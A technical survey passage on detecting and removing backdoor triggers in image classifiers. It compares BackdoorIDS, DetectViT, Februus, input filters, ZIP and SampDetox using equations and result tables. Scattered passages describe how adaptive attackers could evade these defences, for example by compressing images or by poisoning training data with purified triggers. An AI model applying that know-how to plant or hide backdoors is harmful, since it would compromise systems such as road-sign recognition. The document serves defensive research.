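|---|---|---|---|
| TrojViT | 87.60% / 21.44% | 50.20% / 25.80% | 5.00% / 10.84% |
| Low-Frequency | 100% / 17.05% | 0% / 30.33% | 0% / 26.00% |
| Label-Consistent | 0% / 20.21% | 78.60% / 25.52% | 14.60% / 25.47% |
| Optimised blended trigger | 88.20% / 20.86% | 73.44% / 23.98% | 44.96% / 12.78% |

TrojViT puts the backdoor in the classifier on top of the encoder and leaves the encoder unchanged, so the embeddings of triggered images show little sign of an attack. Low-Frequency hides its trigger in gradual changes of brightness and colour across the picture. DetectViT suggests that such triggers leave the embedding close to that of a clean image. Label-Consistent poisons the training data without changing any labels.

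These results weaken the claim that all patch and blended triggers hijack attention, or at least that the hijacking always produces a visible jump. A careless implementation is unlikely to explain the results, because the team developed BackdoorIDS themselves. Each of the three detectors misses at least one attack that another catches, so a defender could combine them, though their false alarms would add up.

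The DetectViT tests included a trigger from the BadViT attack, about the size of one patch. BackdoorIDS caught 80.79% of the images with this trigger. This is close to the 75% expected if it missed every image in which the trigger stayed uncovered, although the misses could have other causes.

For two of the attacks that both papers cover, BackdoorIDS raised fewer false alarms in the second paper. Its false positive rate was 16.88% for the transformer version of BadCLIP and 15.96% for BadVision, with detection rates of 93.24% and 96.00%. For Drupe, now tested on a transformer encoder, the false positive rate rose from 19.18% to 22.11% and the detection rate from 82.75% to 95.09%.

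DetectViT reads the attention weights directly. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which usually focus on different areas of a clean image. A patch trigger tends to draw them all to the same place, while a blended trigger makes some focus narrowly and others broadly. DetectViT measures how similar the heads' attention is and how much their entropies vary, and flags an image if either value is more than three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean images. It caught 90.80% to 100% of triggered images across the nine attacks in the paper, with false positive rates of 0.17% to 7.11%. It needs white-box access and does not work on convolutional networks.

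### Scaling, grid size and compression

The scaling parameter s sets the balance between missed triggers and false alarms. A larger s widens the radius, so more sequences form a single cluster, and both the detection rate and the false positive rate fall. When Huang and colleagues raised s in their tests of BackdoorIDS, the false positive rate dropped sharply at first while detection declined only slightly, so they recommend a large value when the user knows nothing about the attack. A user with some clean images could raise s until the false alarms became tolerable, but could not measure how many triggers this would miss.

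A coarser grid has a similar effect. With 8 × 8 patches instead of 16 × 16, the false positive rate for the transformer version of BadCLIP fell from 25.76% to 6.67%, and detection fell from 95.84% to 86.4%. Many users would probably prefer this setting, which also requires about 48 masked images instead of 192 and so should be faster. The random order of masking had little effect on the detection rate for this attack, which stayed between 95.04% and 96.48% over ten different orders.

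Strong JPEG compression can disable the detector. For the transformer version of BadCLIP, detection stayed stable at moderate compression but failed completely below a quality setting of 40 out of 100. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of fine detail in large images. If the trigger still works at that quality, an attacker could avoid detection by compressing the image before sending it. On the small BadEncoder images, detection fell slightly at a quality of 20, but so few triggers still worked that the ASR did not rise.

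### Speed

BackdoorIDS processes the masked images in parallel. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, it took 0.032 seconds for a small road-sign image, just fast enough for a camera that records 30 frames a second. It took about 0.2 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and 3.2 seconds for an image in the captioning test, where the model took 9.9 seconds to write the caption. PatchProcessing was slower in every setting and took 15.1 seconds per image in the captioning test. DeDe was faster, at 0.99 seconds, but the defender must first train its decoder. In the later tests, DetectViT took 0.023 seconds for the same task because it runs the encoder only once.

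### No test of an adaptive attacker

Huang and colleagues did not test BackdoorIDS against an attacker who knows how it works. In the appendix, they vary the grid, the share of the image masked and the order of the patches, but not the attacks.

An adaptive attacker's simplest option would be to use a trigger that fits inside one patch and accept that the mask will often cover it. An attacker who trains the encoder could also include partly masked triggers in the training data and teach the encoder to move the embedding back gradually as the trigger disappears. That would remove the gap that DBSCAN detects. This training might make the backdoor less reliable, but the random masking order would offer little protection, since the attacker could train on many orders.

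## Februus: cutting out the salient region and repainting it

BackdoorIDS and similar detectors flag an image without giving the user a classification. This is a serious problem for a car approaching a stop sign, because it must decide within moments whether to brake. Waiting for the next frame would not help, since the sticker stays on the sign and the detector would probably flag that frame too.

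Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), a different team from PatchProcessing's, designed Februus for systems that have to act on every input. Februus cuts out the region of an image that most influenced the model, repaints it with a GAN, and gives the repaired image to the model to classify. It does this to every image, without first deciding whether the image carries a trigger. The Februus project page (2020) describes the conference version and links to the code and ten backdoored models.

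Februus assumes that the trigger works on any input and is a visible object, such as a sticker or a tattoo, that an attacker could place in a real scene. The attacker may control the whole training process. The defender needs white-box access to compute Grad-CAM maps. Guo and colleagues note that the trigger also has to be confined to one part of the image.

### Choosing what to remove

Februus computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and scales it to a maximum of 1. A sensitivity parameter sets how much of the image to remove. Sun, Pang and colleagues, who later tested Februus in *Mask and Restore* (2023), treat this parameter as a threshold and remove every part of the image where the map value is higher. Februus covers the removed region with a box of neutral colour.

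The defender chooses the parameter once for each task by finding the largest region that Februus can remove and repaint while accuracy on held-out images falls by less than 2%. Doan and colleagues chose 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, 0.8 for German road signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones. The defender needs no triggered images for this step, but without them can't check whether the region is large enough to cover a trigger.

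If these values are thresholds, they are much higher than SentiNet's 15%. SentiNet can use a large region because it only pastes that region onto other images. Februus has to preserve enough of the original image to classify, so it may leave the edges of a trigger behind.

### Repainting with two discriminators

Removing the region without repainting it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. The network was not trained on images with blank boxes, and the box can hide features needed for classification.

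The GAN's generator receives the image with the region masked and fills the gap. Two discriminators then compare the result with real images. The global discriminator receives the whole image, which helps make the new part fit its surroundings. The local discriminator receives only the repainted region, because a blurry patch that might make little difference to the whole image should be obvious there.

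Each discriminator D outputs a score, and training raises the score for real images and lowers it for repainted ones. D's loss is:

L_D = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x is a real image, x̃ is a repainted one, and E means the average over many images. The last term, with weight λ, makes training more stable by keeping the slope of D close to 1 at x̂, a mixture of a real and a repainted image. Suppose real regions score 3 on average and repainted ones −1. The first two terms then add up to −1 − 3 = −4. If the generator improves until its regions score 2.5, the sum rises to 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the discriminator has to find new differences to lower its loss again.

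The generator has its own loss:

L_generator = E[‖M · (G(x, M) − x)‖] − γ · (E[D_global(x̃)] + E[D_local(x̃)])

M is 1 inside the removed region and 0 elsewhere, and G(x, M) is the generator's output. The first term measures how far the repainted region is from the original pixels. Training on this term alone would tend to produce a blurry average of everything that could plausibly fill the gap. The second term, with weight γ, rewards the generator for high scores from both discriminators.

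Neither loss uses class labels. Doan and colleagues hid regions of random size and position in clean images and trained the generator to fill them in, with the original pixels as the reference. A defender can therefore train it on any number of unlabelled images, provided that they resemble the ones the classifier will receive.

Doan and colleagues contrast this with defences that need costly labelled data. However, Februus still needs some labelled images to measure accuracy when setting the sensitivity parameter, and Doan and colleagues assume that the defender has a labelled test set. Guo and colleagues list Februus as needing no clean data at all, which overlooks both these labelled images and the images used to train the GAN.

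### A triggered and a clean stop sign

In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the "speed limit" map for the stop sign with a sticker was 1.8 in the bottom right quarter and 0 elsewhere. For a clean stop sign, suppose the sign feature has a strength of 3 in the top left quarter and 2 in the others. With a weight of 0.6, the "stop" map is 1.8 in the top left and 1.2 elsewhere. The threshold is 0.8, as for German road signs.

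| | Stop sign with a sticker | Clean stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | Speed limit | Stop |
| Scaled map: top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| Region removed | Bottom right, with the sticker | Top left |
| What the GAN should paint | The missing corner of the sign | The missing corner of the sign |
| Expected final prediction | Stop | Stop |

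Februus removes a quarter of the clean sign because scaling the map to a maximum of 1 guarantees that some part of the map will exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Februus would remove the whole clean sign in this example, leaving the generator no part of the sign to work from.

A stop sign is easy to repair because its shape and colour identify it. Repainting is riskier for a speed limit sign, where a single digit distinguishes 30 from 80. If Februus removes that digit, the GAN can paint a plausible replacement but cannot determine which digit was there.

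### Results on four datasets

Doan and colleagues used a flower as the trigger on CIFAR-10 and Belgian road signs, and a Post-it note on German road signs. For face images of 170 people, they used flag badges on clothing and a facial tattoo. They pasted all the triggers onto the images digitally, so the tests do not cover how lighting or viewing angle would change the look of a real sticker.

The table shows accuracy for an honestly trained model, and for a backdoored model before and after adding Februus.

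| Dataset | Honest model: accuracy | Backdoored model: clean accuracy, before / after | ASR, before / after | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.34% | 90.79% / 90.18% | 100% / 0.25% | 90.08% |
| German road signs | 96.60% | 96.78% / 95.13% | 100% / 0.00% | 96.64% |
| Belgian road signs | 96.63% | 97.04% / 95.60% | 100% / 0.12% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 91.84% | 91.86% / 91.79% | 100% / 0.00% | 91.78% |

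Februus stopped almost every attack, and the model then classified the repaired images about as accurately as it had classified clean ones.

On clean images, Februus barely changed accuracy for faces but lowered it by 1.65 points for German road signs, where the model made about 50% more errors. On both sets of road signs, the model was more accurate on triggered images that Februus had repaired than on clean images it had processed. This is probably because Februus mostly removes the sticker from a triggered image but removes the most informative part of a clean sign.

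Februus raises no false alarms, but its extra errors on clean images still matter when triggers are rare. If 1 road sign in 10,000 carries a trigger, Februus prevents one attack per 10,000 signs and causes about 165 additional errors on the clean ones. For faces, it causes only seven. An ordinary error may be less dangerous than one the attacker chose, but a car could still misread a sign at a bad moment. Februus also doesn't alert the user to an attack. A defender could reduce the extra errors by repainting only images that a separate detector has flagged, but any trigger the detector missed would then get through.

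### Large triggers

A larger trigger forces Februus to remove more of the image, which leaves less context for the GAN to use in repainting. Doan and colleagues tested this by enlarging the Post-it note on German road signs. The ASR after Februus was 1.93% with a note covering 25% of the image and 0% with smaller notes. Accuracy on the repaired images started to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image, and reached 80.61% at 25%.

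The attacker therefore loses control over which class the model predicts but can still cause errors, and about one sign in five is misclassified. Doan and colleagues suggest improving the GAN by training it on more unlabelled images, or by using labels to train it to produce images that the classifier gets right.

They also argue that people would easily notice a trigger this large. A passerby might, but a self-driving car has nobody checking each sign. Drivers are also used to stickers and graffiti on road signs, so a large sticker might not alarm them.

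### Speed

On an RTX 2080 desktop graphics card, Februus took an average of 29.86 milliseconds per image on faces, the slowest of the four tasks, and 6.32 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, measured over 100 images. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, so Februus could just keep up even on faces. Doan and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for autonomous driving.

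They put SentiNet's time for the same task at 23.3 seconds, about 800 times as long. The gap depends on the images and the equipment, and Ma and colleagues later measured a much shorter time for SentiNet. Februus saves time mainly because it has no paste test.

Newer generative models can be much slower. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence that needs no access to the model's internals, but its diffusion model takes 5.87 seconds for a single repaint.

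### Multiple triggers and partial backdoors

Doan and colleagues also tested four more complicated backdoors on the face-recognition model. In the first, either of two flag badges made the model identify the wearer as the same target person. In the second, each trigger had its own target. The third was a partial backdoor, which works only on certain source classes, like the one Tang and colleagues used to defeat SentiNet. The fourth used a trigger made of several separate pieces, so the GAN had to repair more than one area.

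| Backdoor | ASR, before / after | Accuracy on triggered images, after | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers, same target | 100% / 0.01% | 91.28% | 91.87% / 90.56% |
| Several triggers, different targets | 100% / 0.04% | 91.80% | 91.87% / 91.02% |
| Partial backdoor | 97.95% / 15.24% | 83.61% | 90.72% / 89.60% |
| Trigger in several pieces | 100% / 0.32% | 91.42% | 91.81% / 91.36% |

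Having several triggers makes little difference because Februus handles each image separately. It removes whichever trigger is in the image and needs no information about how many others exist or which classes they target.

The partial backdoor was harder to stop. It was meant to work on 50 of the 170 people, although it also worked on up to 17.7% of images of the others. Februus still did much better against it than SentiNet's paste test did against Tang and colleagues' backdoor, because Februus relies only on the trigger standing out in the image that contains it, not on the trigger working on other images.

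Even so, about one attack in seven succeeded, possibly because this model responds to a combination of the trigger and the person's face. Part of the map's brightness may therefore fall on the face, and Februus may remove less of the trigger. If each attempt had an independent 15.24% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Doan and colleagues say that Februus could lower the ASR further, but only by reducing accuracy.

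The Februus paper also tests triggers moved to new positions after training. It reports that Grad-CAM still found them and shows examples of successful removal, but gives no success rates for this test.

### Attacks on the saliency map

Februus depends on an accurate saliency map, so an attacker who knows this could try to keep the trigger out of the map. Doan and colleagues considered three ways to do this.

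In the first, the attacker trains the model to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. On Belgian road signs, a weak version of this attack had little or no effect on Februus. With a strong version, both the ASR and the model's accuracy fell, and the model's average confidence in its predictions dropped below 20%, which a defender would probably notice. Training the model to highlight a different area or a random one gave similar results.

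This is better evidence than SentiNet's tests gave because the attacker controls the training. But it covers only a few training methods, and one failed attack does not rule out a better one. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) later showed that a backdoored model could mislead SentiNet's saliency maps, and extended the tests to Februus.

The second approach adds noise across the whole image during the attack. Enough noise misled Grad-CAM, but it also stopped the model from responding to the trigger, so the attack failed.

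The third approach confines the noise to the trigger. Doan and colleagues did not test it and relied on Chou and colleagues' experiments with adversarial patches, where a minority of attempts succeeded. The success rate against Februus and a backdoored model could be higher or lower.

Doan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the GAN's training. A defender who downloads an inpainting model instead of training one would also have to trust its source.

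### Triggers that vary

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) tested Februus on triggers whose pattern and position vary from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 100% before Februus and still 80.5%, 81.7% and 72% after it for three versions of the attack. For a fixed trigger, the ASR fell to 0.25%, the same figure Doan and colleagues reported.

The weakness may be that Februus finds the trigger but removes too little of it. Grad-CAM maps in the same paper show that the backdoored models focus mainly on the triggers. A model that has learned to respond to many different patterns might also respond to whatever remains around the edge of the hole, but the paper does not test this explanation.

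Sun and colleagues found that Februus has a similar weakness against Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, which are often split into fragments. On CIFAR-10, Februus left the ASR at 68.1% with one type of saliency map and 35.9% with another.

### Larger networks

Sun and colleagues also tested Februus on ordinary patch triggers, using the GANs that Doan and colleagues had released. They found that Grad-CAM did not work well on deeper networks and replaced it with two newer variants, XGradCAM and GradCAM++. For each test, they tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and reported the one with the best combined accuracy on clean and triggered images. This favours Februus, since a real defender would have no triggered images to use in choosing the threshold.

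In each cell, the first figure is for XGradCAM and the second is for GradCAM++.

| Images and network | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the small network Doan and colleagues used | 90.0% / 91.2% | 2.7% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 83.9% / 88.4% | 11.0% / 6.1% |
| German road signs, ResNet18 | 50.9% / 73.9% | 38.0% / 14.6% |
| Faces, ResNet18 | 93.6% / 92.8% | 0.2% / 1.1% |
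| Faces, ResNet50 | 89.5% / 89.4% | 5.8% / 5.9% |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 75.6% / 77.1% | 17.7% / 16.1% |

On the small network, Februus performed nearly as well as in its original tests. Its other results depended heavily on the network and the type of map. For road signs, switching from XGradCAM to GradCAM++ cut the ASR by more than half. Doan and colleagues also used VGG-16 for faces and reported an ASR of 0%. Sun and colleagues used different triggers, mostly small patches and icons, which may explain part of the difference.

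Februus reduced accuracy on clean faces more than in the original tests, from 95.5% to 65.5% or 63.1% with ResNet50 and from 91.5% to 81.3% or 80.5% with VGG-16. A 30-point loss would make Februus unusable for most purposes, and a defender following Doan and colleagues' procedure would reject any setting that caused it. A stricter setting would preserve more of each face but might leave more triggers in place.

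### Locating the trigger with a generative model

Sun and colleagues' own defence uses a generative model both to find the trigger and to repaint it. The model is a masked autoencoder, which learns to restore images that are mostly hidden. It divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid, hides a random 75% of the squares and restores them. The defence repeats this with 25 different masks and gives each square two scores. One is higher if the restored square looks unlike the original, and the other is higher if hiding the square tends to change the classifier's prediction.

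The defence then runs ten rounds of refinement that test groups of neighbouring squares, since a patch trigger usually covers adjacent ones. It repaints the squares with the highest combined scores, up to about a quarter of the image. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it also works with black-box access.

On the same face models, this left an ASR of 1.6% to 2.2% with ResNet50 and 4.5% to 5.2% with VGG-16, depending on autoencoder size. These rates are well below those for Februus, which suggests that inaccurate saliency maps cause many of its failures on larger networks. The comparison is not conclusive because the two defences also repaint images differently.

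The autoencoder is pretrained on ImageNet, so the defender does not need to train a GAN for each task. However, it can damage clean images. On 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 59.0% with the smaller autoencoder and to 69.5% with the larger one.

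## ZIP and SampDetox: regenerating the whole image with a diffusion model

Februus can repair an image only after its saliency map has found the trigger. In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), Do, Harikumar and colleagues found that Februus had some effect on patch triggers but was useless against patterns that cover the whole image. A defender can avoid having to find the trigger by redrawing the whole image with a generative model, relying on the model to reproduce ordinary objects but not the trigger.

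### VIF and AIF

Do and colleagues train a filter network that redraws each image before the classifier receives it. In one version, Variational Input Filtering (VIF), the filter is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from that code. Its loss is:

L = −log p(y | x°) + λ₁ · ‖x° − x‖ + λ₂ · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

Here x is a clean image of class y, x° is the filtered image, and p(y | x°) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The first two terms reward the filter for keeping the image recognisable. In the last term, q(z | x) is the distribution of codes for the image, and the KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from random noise, N(0, I). Penalising this distance limits how much information the code can hold, so the filter has to discard some detail, ideally the trigger.

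A larger λ₂ discards more. Do and colleagues settled on 0.003 by measuring accuracy on triggered images, which a real defender would not have.

Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF) adds a second network that generates triggers. It adds patterns to clean images to push the classifier towards randomly chosen classes, while the filter learns to undo the change. The generator sometimes defeated the filter by making ever larger triggers, so Do and colleagues capped the trigger size.

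On handwritten digits and German road signs, both filters cut the ASR from about 100% to less than 2% for most attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell below 6% for most attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than 8 points. The attacks included Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers. The hardest triggers to remove were whole pictures blended into the image. The table gives the ASR for these triggers, including the results for a plain filter without VIF's compression penalty or AIF's generator.

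| Dataset | Plain filter | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.48% | 10.52% | 1.96% |
| German road signs | 52.27% | 12.12% | 7.47% |
| Faces | 59.39% | 14.32% | 18.40% |

The face classifier was only about 79% accurate, so some of the remaining "successes" on faces are probably ordinary errors.

The same filters can also work as detectors. Do and colleagues ran the classifier on both the original and the filtered image, flagged the input if the two predictions differed, and otherwise kept the original prediction. Clean images whose predictions change after filtering therefore cause false alarms instead of lost accuracy. On models without backdoors, the detector using AIF wrongly flagged 8.63% of clean images for CIFAR-10 and 0.50% for road signs.

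Both filters need labelled clean images and gradients from the classifier. Do and colleagues trained them on 70% of each standard test set, which is 7,000 images for CIFAR-10. Using a pretrained diffusion model can avoid both requirements.

### What noise does to a trigger

The equation for adding noise to an image, which a diffusion model then learns to remove, is:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

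Here x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the image after t steps, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. Each step i has a noise level βᵢ between 0 and 1, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − βᵢ) over the first t steps, so ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the image turns into pure noise.

Suppose pixels run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and a defender adds noise until ᾱₜ = 0.8. The equation multiplies the image by √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The next table compares three features of a greyscale image 32 pixels wide. The faint trigger is a fine checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 0.1 lighter or darker.

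| Feature | Contrast after scaling | Noise, averaged over the feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the faint trigger | 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Sign of 20 × 20 pixels, 0.8 lighter than its background | 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.72 | 0.45 / 20 = 0.022 | 32 |
| White patch of 3 × 3 pixels on black | 2 × 0.89 = 1.79 | 0.45 / 3 = 0.15 | 12 |

The sign is still detectable because most of the noise cancels out when averaged over the sign's 400 pixels. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not reveal the checkerboard, because its lighter and darker pixels cancel out too. A diffusion model that removes the noise should therefore restore the sign and leave out the checkerboard.

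The white patch also stands out clearly from the noise, so the diffusion model may well redraw it. With much stronger noise, at ᾱₜ = 0.2, a single pixel of the patch would be only as strong as the noise around it (both 0.89). The patch as a whole would still stand out by a factor of 3, and many real details would already be lost.

Noise alone does not fully hide the faint trigger either. In 2024, Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox*, derived the KL divergence between the noisy versions of a clean image and its triggered copy:

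KL = ½ · ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · ‖x_clean − x_triggered‖²

They proved that this value falls as the noise increases. At 0, nobody could tell the two versions apart. For ᾱₜ = 0.8, it is ½ × 4 × 1,024 × 0.01 ≈ 20 for the checkerboard and ½ × 4 × 9 × 4 = 72 for the patch. A classifier that has learned the checkerboard could still recognise it by combining evidence from all 1,024 pixels. The defence therefore depends on the denoising step, where a diffusion model that was not trained on the pattern should remove it as if it were noise.

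In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) tested plain noising and denoising with DiffPure, a method designed to remove adversarial changes from images. On Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, DiffPure cut the ASR of a blended trigger from 99.85% to 43.82%, but it cut the ASR of a patch trigger only from 94.53% to 91.41%.

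### ZIP: blurring the image, then restoring it

ZIP (zero-shot image purification), Shi and colleagues' defence, damages the trigger before the diffusion model regenerates the image. It needs no clean images and only black-box access to the classifier.

The damage comes from a linear transformation A, usually a blur. A replaces each small block of pixels with its average, and a second operation, A†, copies that average back to every pixel in the block. A†A x is therefore a blurred copy of the received image x. For example, a 2 × 2 block with the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 becomes four zeros, so a fine black-and-white pattern turns grey. The blur also removes real edges and textures, which the diffusion model has to replace.

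ZIP starts from pure noise and denoises it in steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise εₜ in the current image xₜ, and ZIP makes a correction:

x̂ₜ = √ᾱₜ · A†A x + (I − A†A) xₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · A†A εₜ

The first term inserts the coarse shapes of the blurred input, and the last adds the amount of noise they should carry at this step. The middle term keeps the fine detail that the diffusion model has produced so far. ZIP then mixes the corrected image with the uncorrected one:

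x̃ₜ = (1 − ᾱₜ^λ) · x̂ₜ + ᾱₜ^λ · xₜ

Early in the process ᾱₜ is close to 0, so the blurred input controls the result. Later the diffusion model has more influence. When ᾱₜ is 0.8, the uncorrected image has a weight of 0.64 if λ = 2 but only 0.11 if λ = 10. Shi and colleagues used λ = 2 against blended triggers and λ = 10 against patches. A defender could not make this choice without knowing the type of trigger.

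The derivation in the ZIP paper also shows that the finished image still contains a blurred copy of the trigger. The copy may be harmless if the trigger is a fine pattern. But blurring a plain yellow sticker changes little except its edges, so ZIP could leave much of it in place. ZIP was tested on patches with randomly generated patterns, which should be easier to destroy.

### ZIP's results

Shi and colleagues tested a fixed patch, a patch whose position and appearance vary, and a pattern blended into the image at 20% strength. The table shows results averaged over the three attacks.

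| Images | No defence: clean accuracy / ASR | Blur only: clean accuracy / ASR | ZIP: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.62% / 99.56% | 51.98% / 8.64% | 77.23% / 5.87% |
| German road signs | 96.65% / 99.96% | 93.55% / 7.98% | 95.79% / 7.10% |
| Imagenette | 87.27% / 89.11% | 81.75% / 42.75% | 84.24% / 8.94% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the protection against the attack comes from blurring, which lowers accuracy by 31 points, and the diffusion model recovers 25 of them. The ASR for road signs probably overstates the remaining danger because it includes signs that already belonged to the target class. With no defence, the varying patch had an ASR of 100%, yet the classifier was still right on 5.70% of triggered signs, which must have been signs of that class.

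ZIP is most useful when the trigger has no single location. Shi and colleagues compared ZIP on CIFAR-10 with Sun and colleagues' masked autoencoder, which locates a trigger and repaints it. For the patch trigger, the ASR was 1.12% after the autoencoder and 5.53% after ZIP. For the blended trigger, it was 99.88% after the autoencoder and 7.75% after ZIP.

### An attacker who runs ZIP first

Shi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about ZIP. The attacker adds the trigger to 5% of the training images, runs ZIP on them, gives them the target label and trains the classifier on the result. The classifier then learns to respond to whatever ZIP leaves behind. The attack itself uses the original trigger.

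| Defence | Patch: ASR | Blended trigger: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00% | 21.83% |
| ZIP with blur and greyscale, as the attacker expected | 79.89% | 75.21% |
| ZIP with blur only | 18.47% | 28.83% |
| ZIP with greyscale only | 73.52% | 40.71% |

The original trigger usually fails on the undefended model, but ZIP turns it into the version the model has learned. Running the defence therefore makes the attack more than three times as successful.

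Shi and colleagues recommend varying the transformation, because the attacker may not know which one the defender uses. Switching to blur alone worked, but switching to greyscale alone still left an ASR of 73.52% for the patch. They did not test an attacker who prepares for several transformations at once.

### SampDetox: light noise everywhere, strong noise where needed

Yang and colleagues first measured how much noise it takes to disable different triggers. They applied each of ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the trigger's visibility and robustness in every image. They calculated visibility from structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Robustness was the amount of noise needed to change the classifier's prediction.

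Triggers with a visibility below 0.13 all had a robustness below 0.18. A slightly warped image scored 0.005 for visibility and 0.072 for robustness, while one with broad stripes scored 0.197 and 0.432. The triggers that could withstand strong noise were therefore the easiest to locate. A small checkerboard patch scored only 0.045 for visibility because it changes few pixels, although a person would probably notice it.

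SampDetox uses this pattern in two stages. The first stage adds 20 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps of noise to the whole image, then removes the noise. Under the standard version of the noise schedule that Yang and colleagues used, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is weaker than both the noise and the faint trigger in the worked example. This stage works against blended triggers, which suggests that these backdoors depend on fine details that even light denoising disturbs.

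SampDetox then compares the result with the original image, pixel by pixel. The diffusion model should reproduce ordinary content closely but make larger changes to a bold trigger it has never seen. In the second stage, SampDetox adds up to 120 steps of noise to each pixel, depending on how much the pixel changed. For example, a pixel on the stop sign with a difference score of 0.05 would get 6 steps, and one on the sticker with a score of 0.8 would get 96. The diffusion model then denoises each pixel from its own starting level, so it redraws the sticker while leaving most of the sign almost untouched.

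The published algorithm multiplies the 120 steps by pixel similarity, which would add the most noise to the parts that changed least. The rest of the paper makes clear that Yang and colleagues intended the opposite.

### SampDetox's results

Yang and colleagues compared SampDetox with ZIP on ten attacks. These are five of their results for CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | No defence: clean accuracy / ASR | ZIP: clean accuracy / ASR | SampDetox: clean accuracy / ASR |
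|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 92.00% / 99.97% | 88.12% / 7.17% | 89.57% / 2.11% |
| Blended cartoon | 93.85% / 99.51% | 88.51% / 8.72% | 90.23% / 1.96% |
| Input-specific | 91.09% / 98.19% | 87.96% / 2.75% | 88.52% / 1.45% |
| Slight warping | 91.43% / 91.05% | 86.91% / 8.36% | 89.34% / 5.59% |
| Broad stripes | 84.94% / 98.50% | 82.15% / 36.58% | 83.71% / 11.03% |

Over all ten attacks, SampDetox left an average ASR of 3.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. ZIP left 8.8% and lowered accuracy to 86.3%.

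The stripes were the hardest trigger for both defences. They change gradually across the image, so neither a blur nor light noise removes them. The first stage of SampDetox left their ASR at 92.33%, and adding the second stage cut it to 11.03%. Even then, the classifier was right on only 65.06% of the repaired images, so about a third of the attacks still caused an error. The first stage alone was enough for the blended cartoon, leaving an ASR of 1.86%.

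Yang and colleagues chose the numbers of noise steps by testing on these same ten attacks. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, since a defender could not tune SampDetox against an unknown trigger.

SampDetox is also faster than ZIP. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.04 seconds without a defence, 13.9 seconds with ZIP and 0.50 seconds with SampDetox. A shortcut called DDIM, which denoises in larger jumps, cut these times to 0.35 seconds for ZIP and 0.065 seconds for SampDetox, which is about how long a camera recording 30 frames a second takes to capture two frames.

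Shi and colleagues made ZIP 33 times faster by tiling small images into one large image and purifying them together. This helps when many images arrive at once, but a car would have to wait until it had collected enough images to tile.

### Tougher triggers and natural triggers

Yang and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks that add noise during training to make the trigger more robust. The noise mostly disabled the warping backdoor, whose ASR at the highest noise level was 1.36% even without a defence. The small patch kept an ASR of 97.12% at a moderate noise level, but SampDetox cut it to 2.16%.

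The test that defeated ZIP trained the classifier on images that ZIP had already processed, but neither attack on SampDetox tried the equivalent. SampDetox also leaves predictable traces, so an attacker could try the same approach against it. Its random noise may offer little protection, because ZIP also starts from random noise and was still defeated.

An attacker can also defeat SampDetox by choosing a trigger that the diffusion model can generate. In one attack, the trigger is a combination of two ordinary pictures placed side by side. SampDetox reduced its ASR only from 90.17% to 37.28%, because the diffusion model reproduced both pictures. Yang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with some physical objects. The glasses that Chen and colleagues used as a trigger could be an example, since the training images for a diffusion model of faces will include many pairs of glasses.

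### Later tests by other teams

Later tests of ZIP gave much worse results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared it with TRIM, their own defence, which repaints one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. The table gives their averages for ZIP.

| Test | Clean accuracy, before / after | ASR, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five attacks | 91.89% / 80.19% | 97.94% / 35.23% |
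| CIFAR-10, three attacks with 7 × 7 triggers | 83.41% / 68.75% | 96.98% / 63.93% |
| ImageNet-10, five attacks | 81.58% / 61.49% | 78.45% / 42.61% |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, ZIP left an ASR of 5.56% for a small patch and 3.62% for a blended trigger, much as in its original tests, but 88.20% for the Label-Consistent attack. For the three attacks tested with both 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 triggers, the average ASR after ZIP rose from 39.1% at the smaller size to 63.9% at the larger. This fits the idea that a larger patch survives blurring better.

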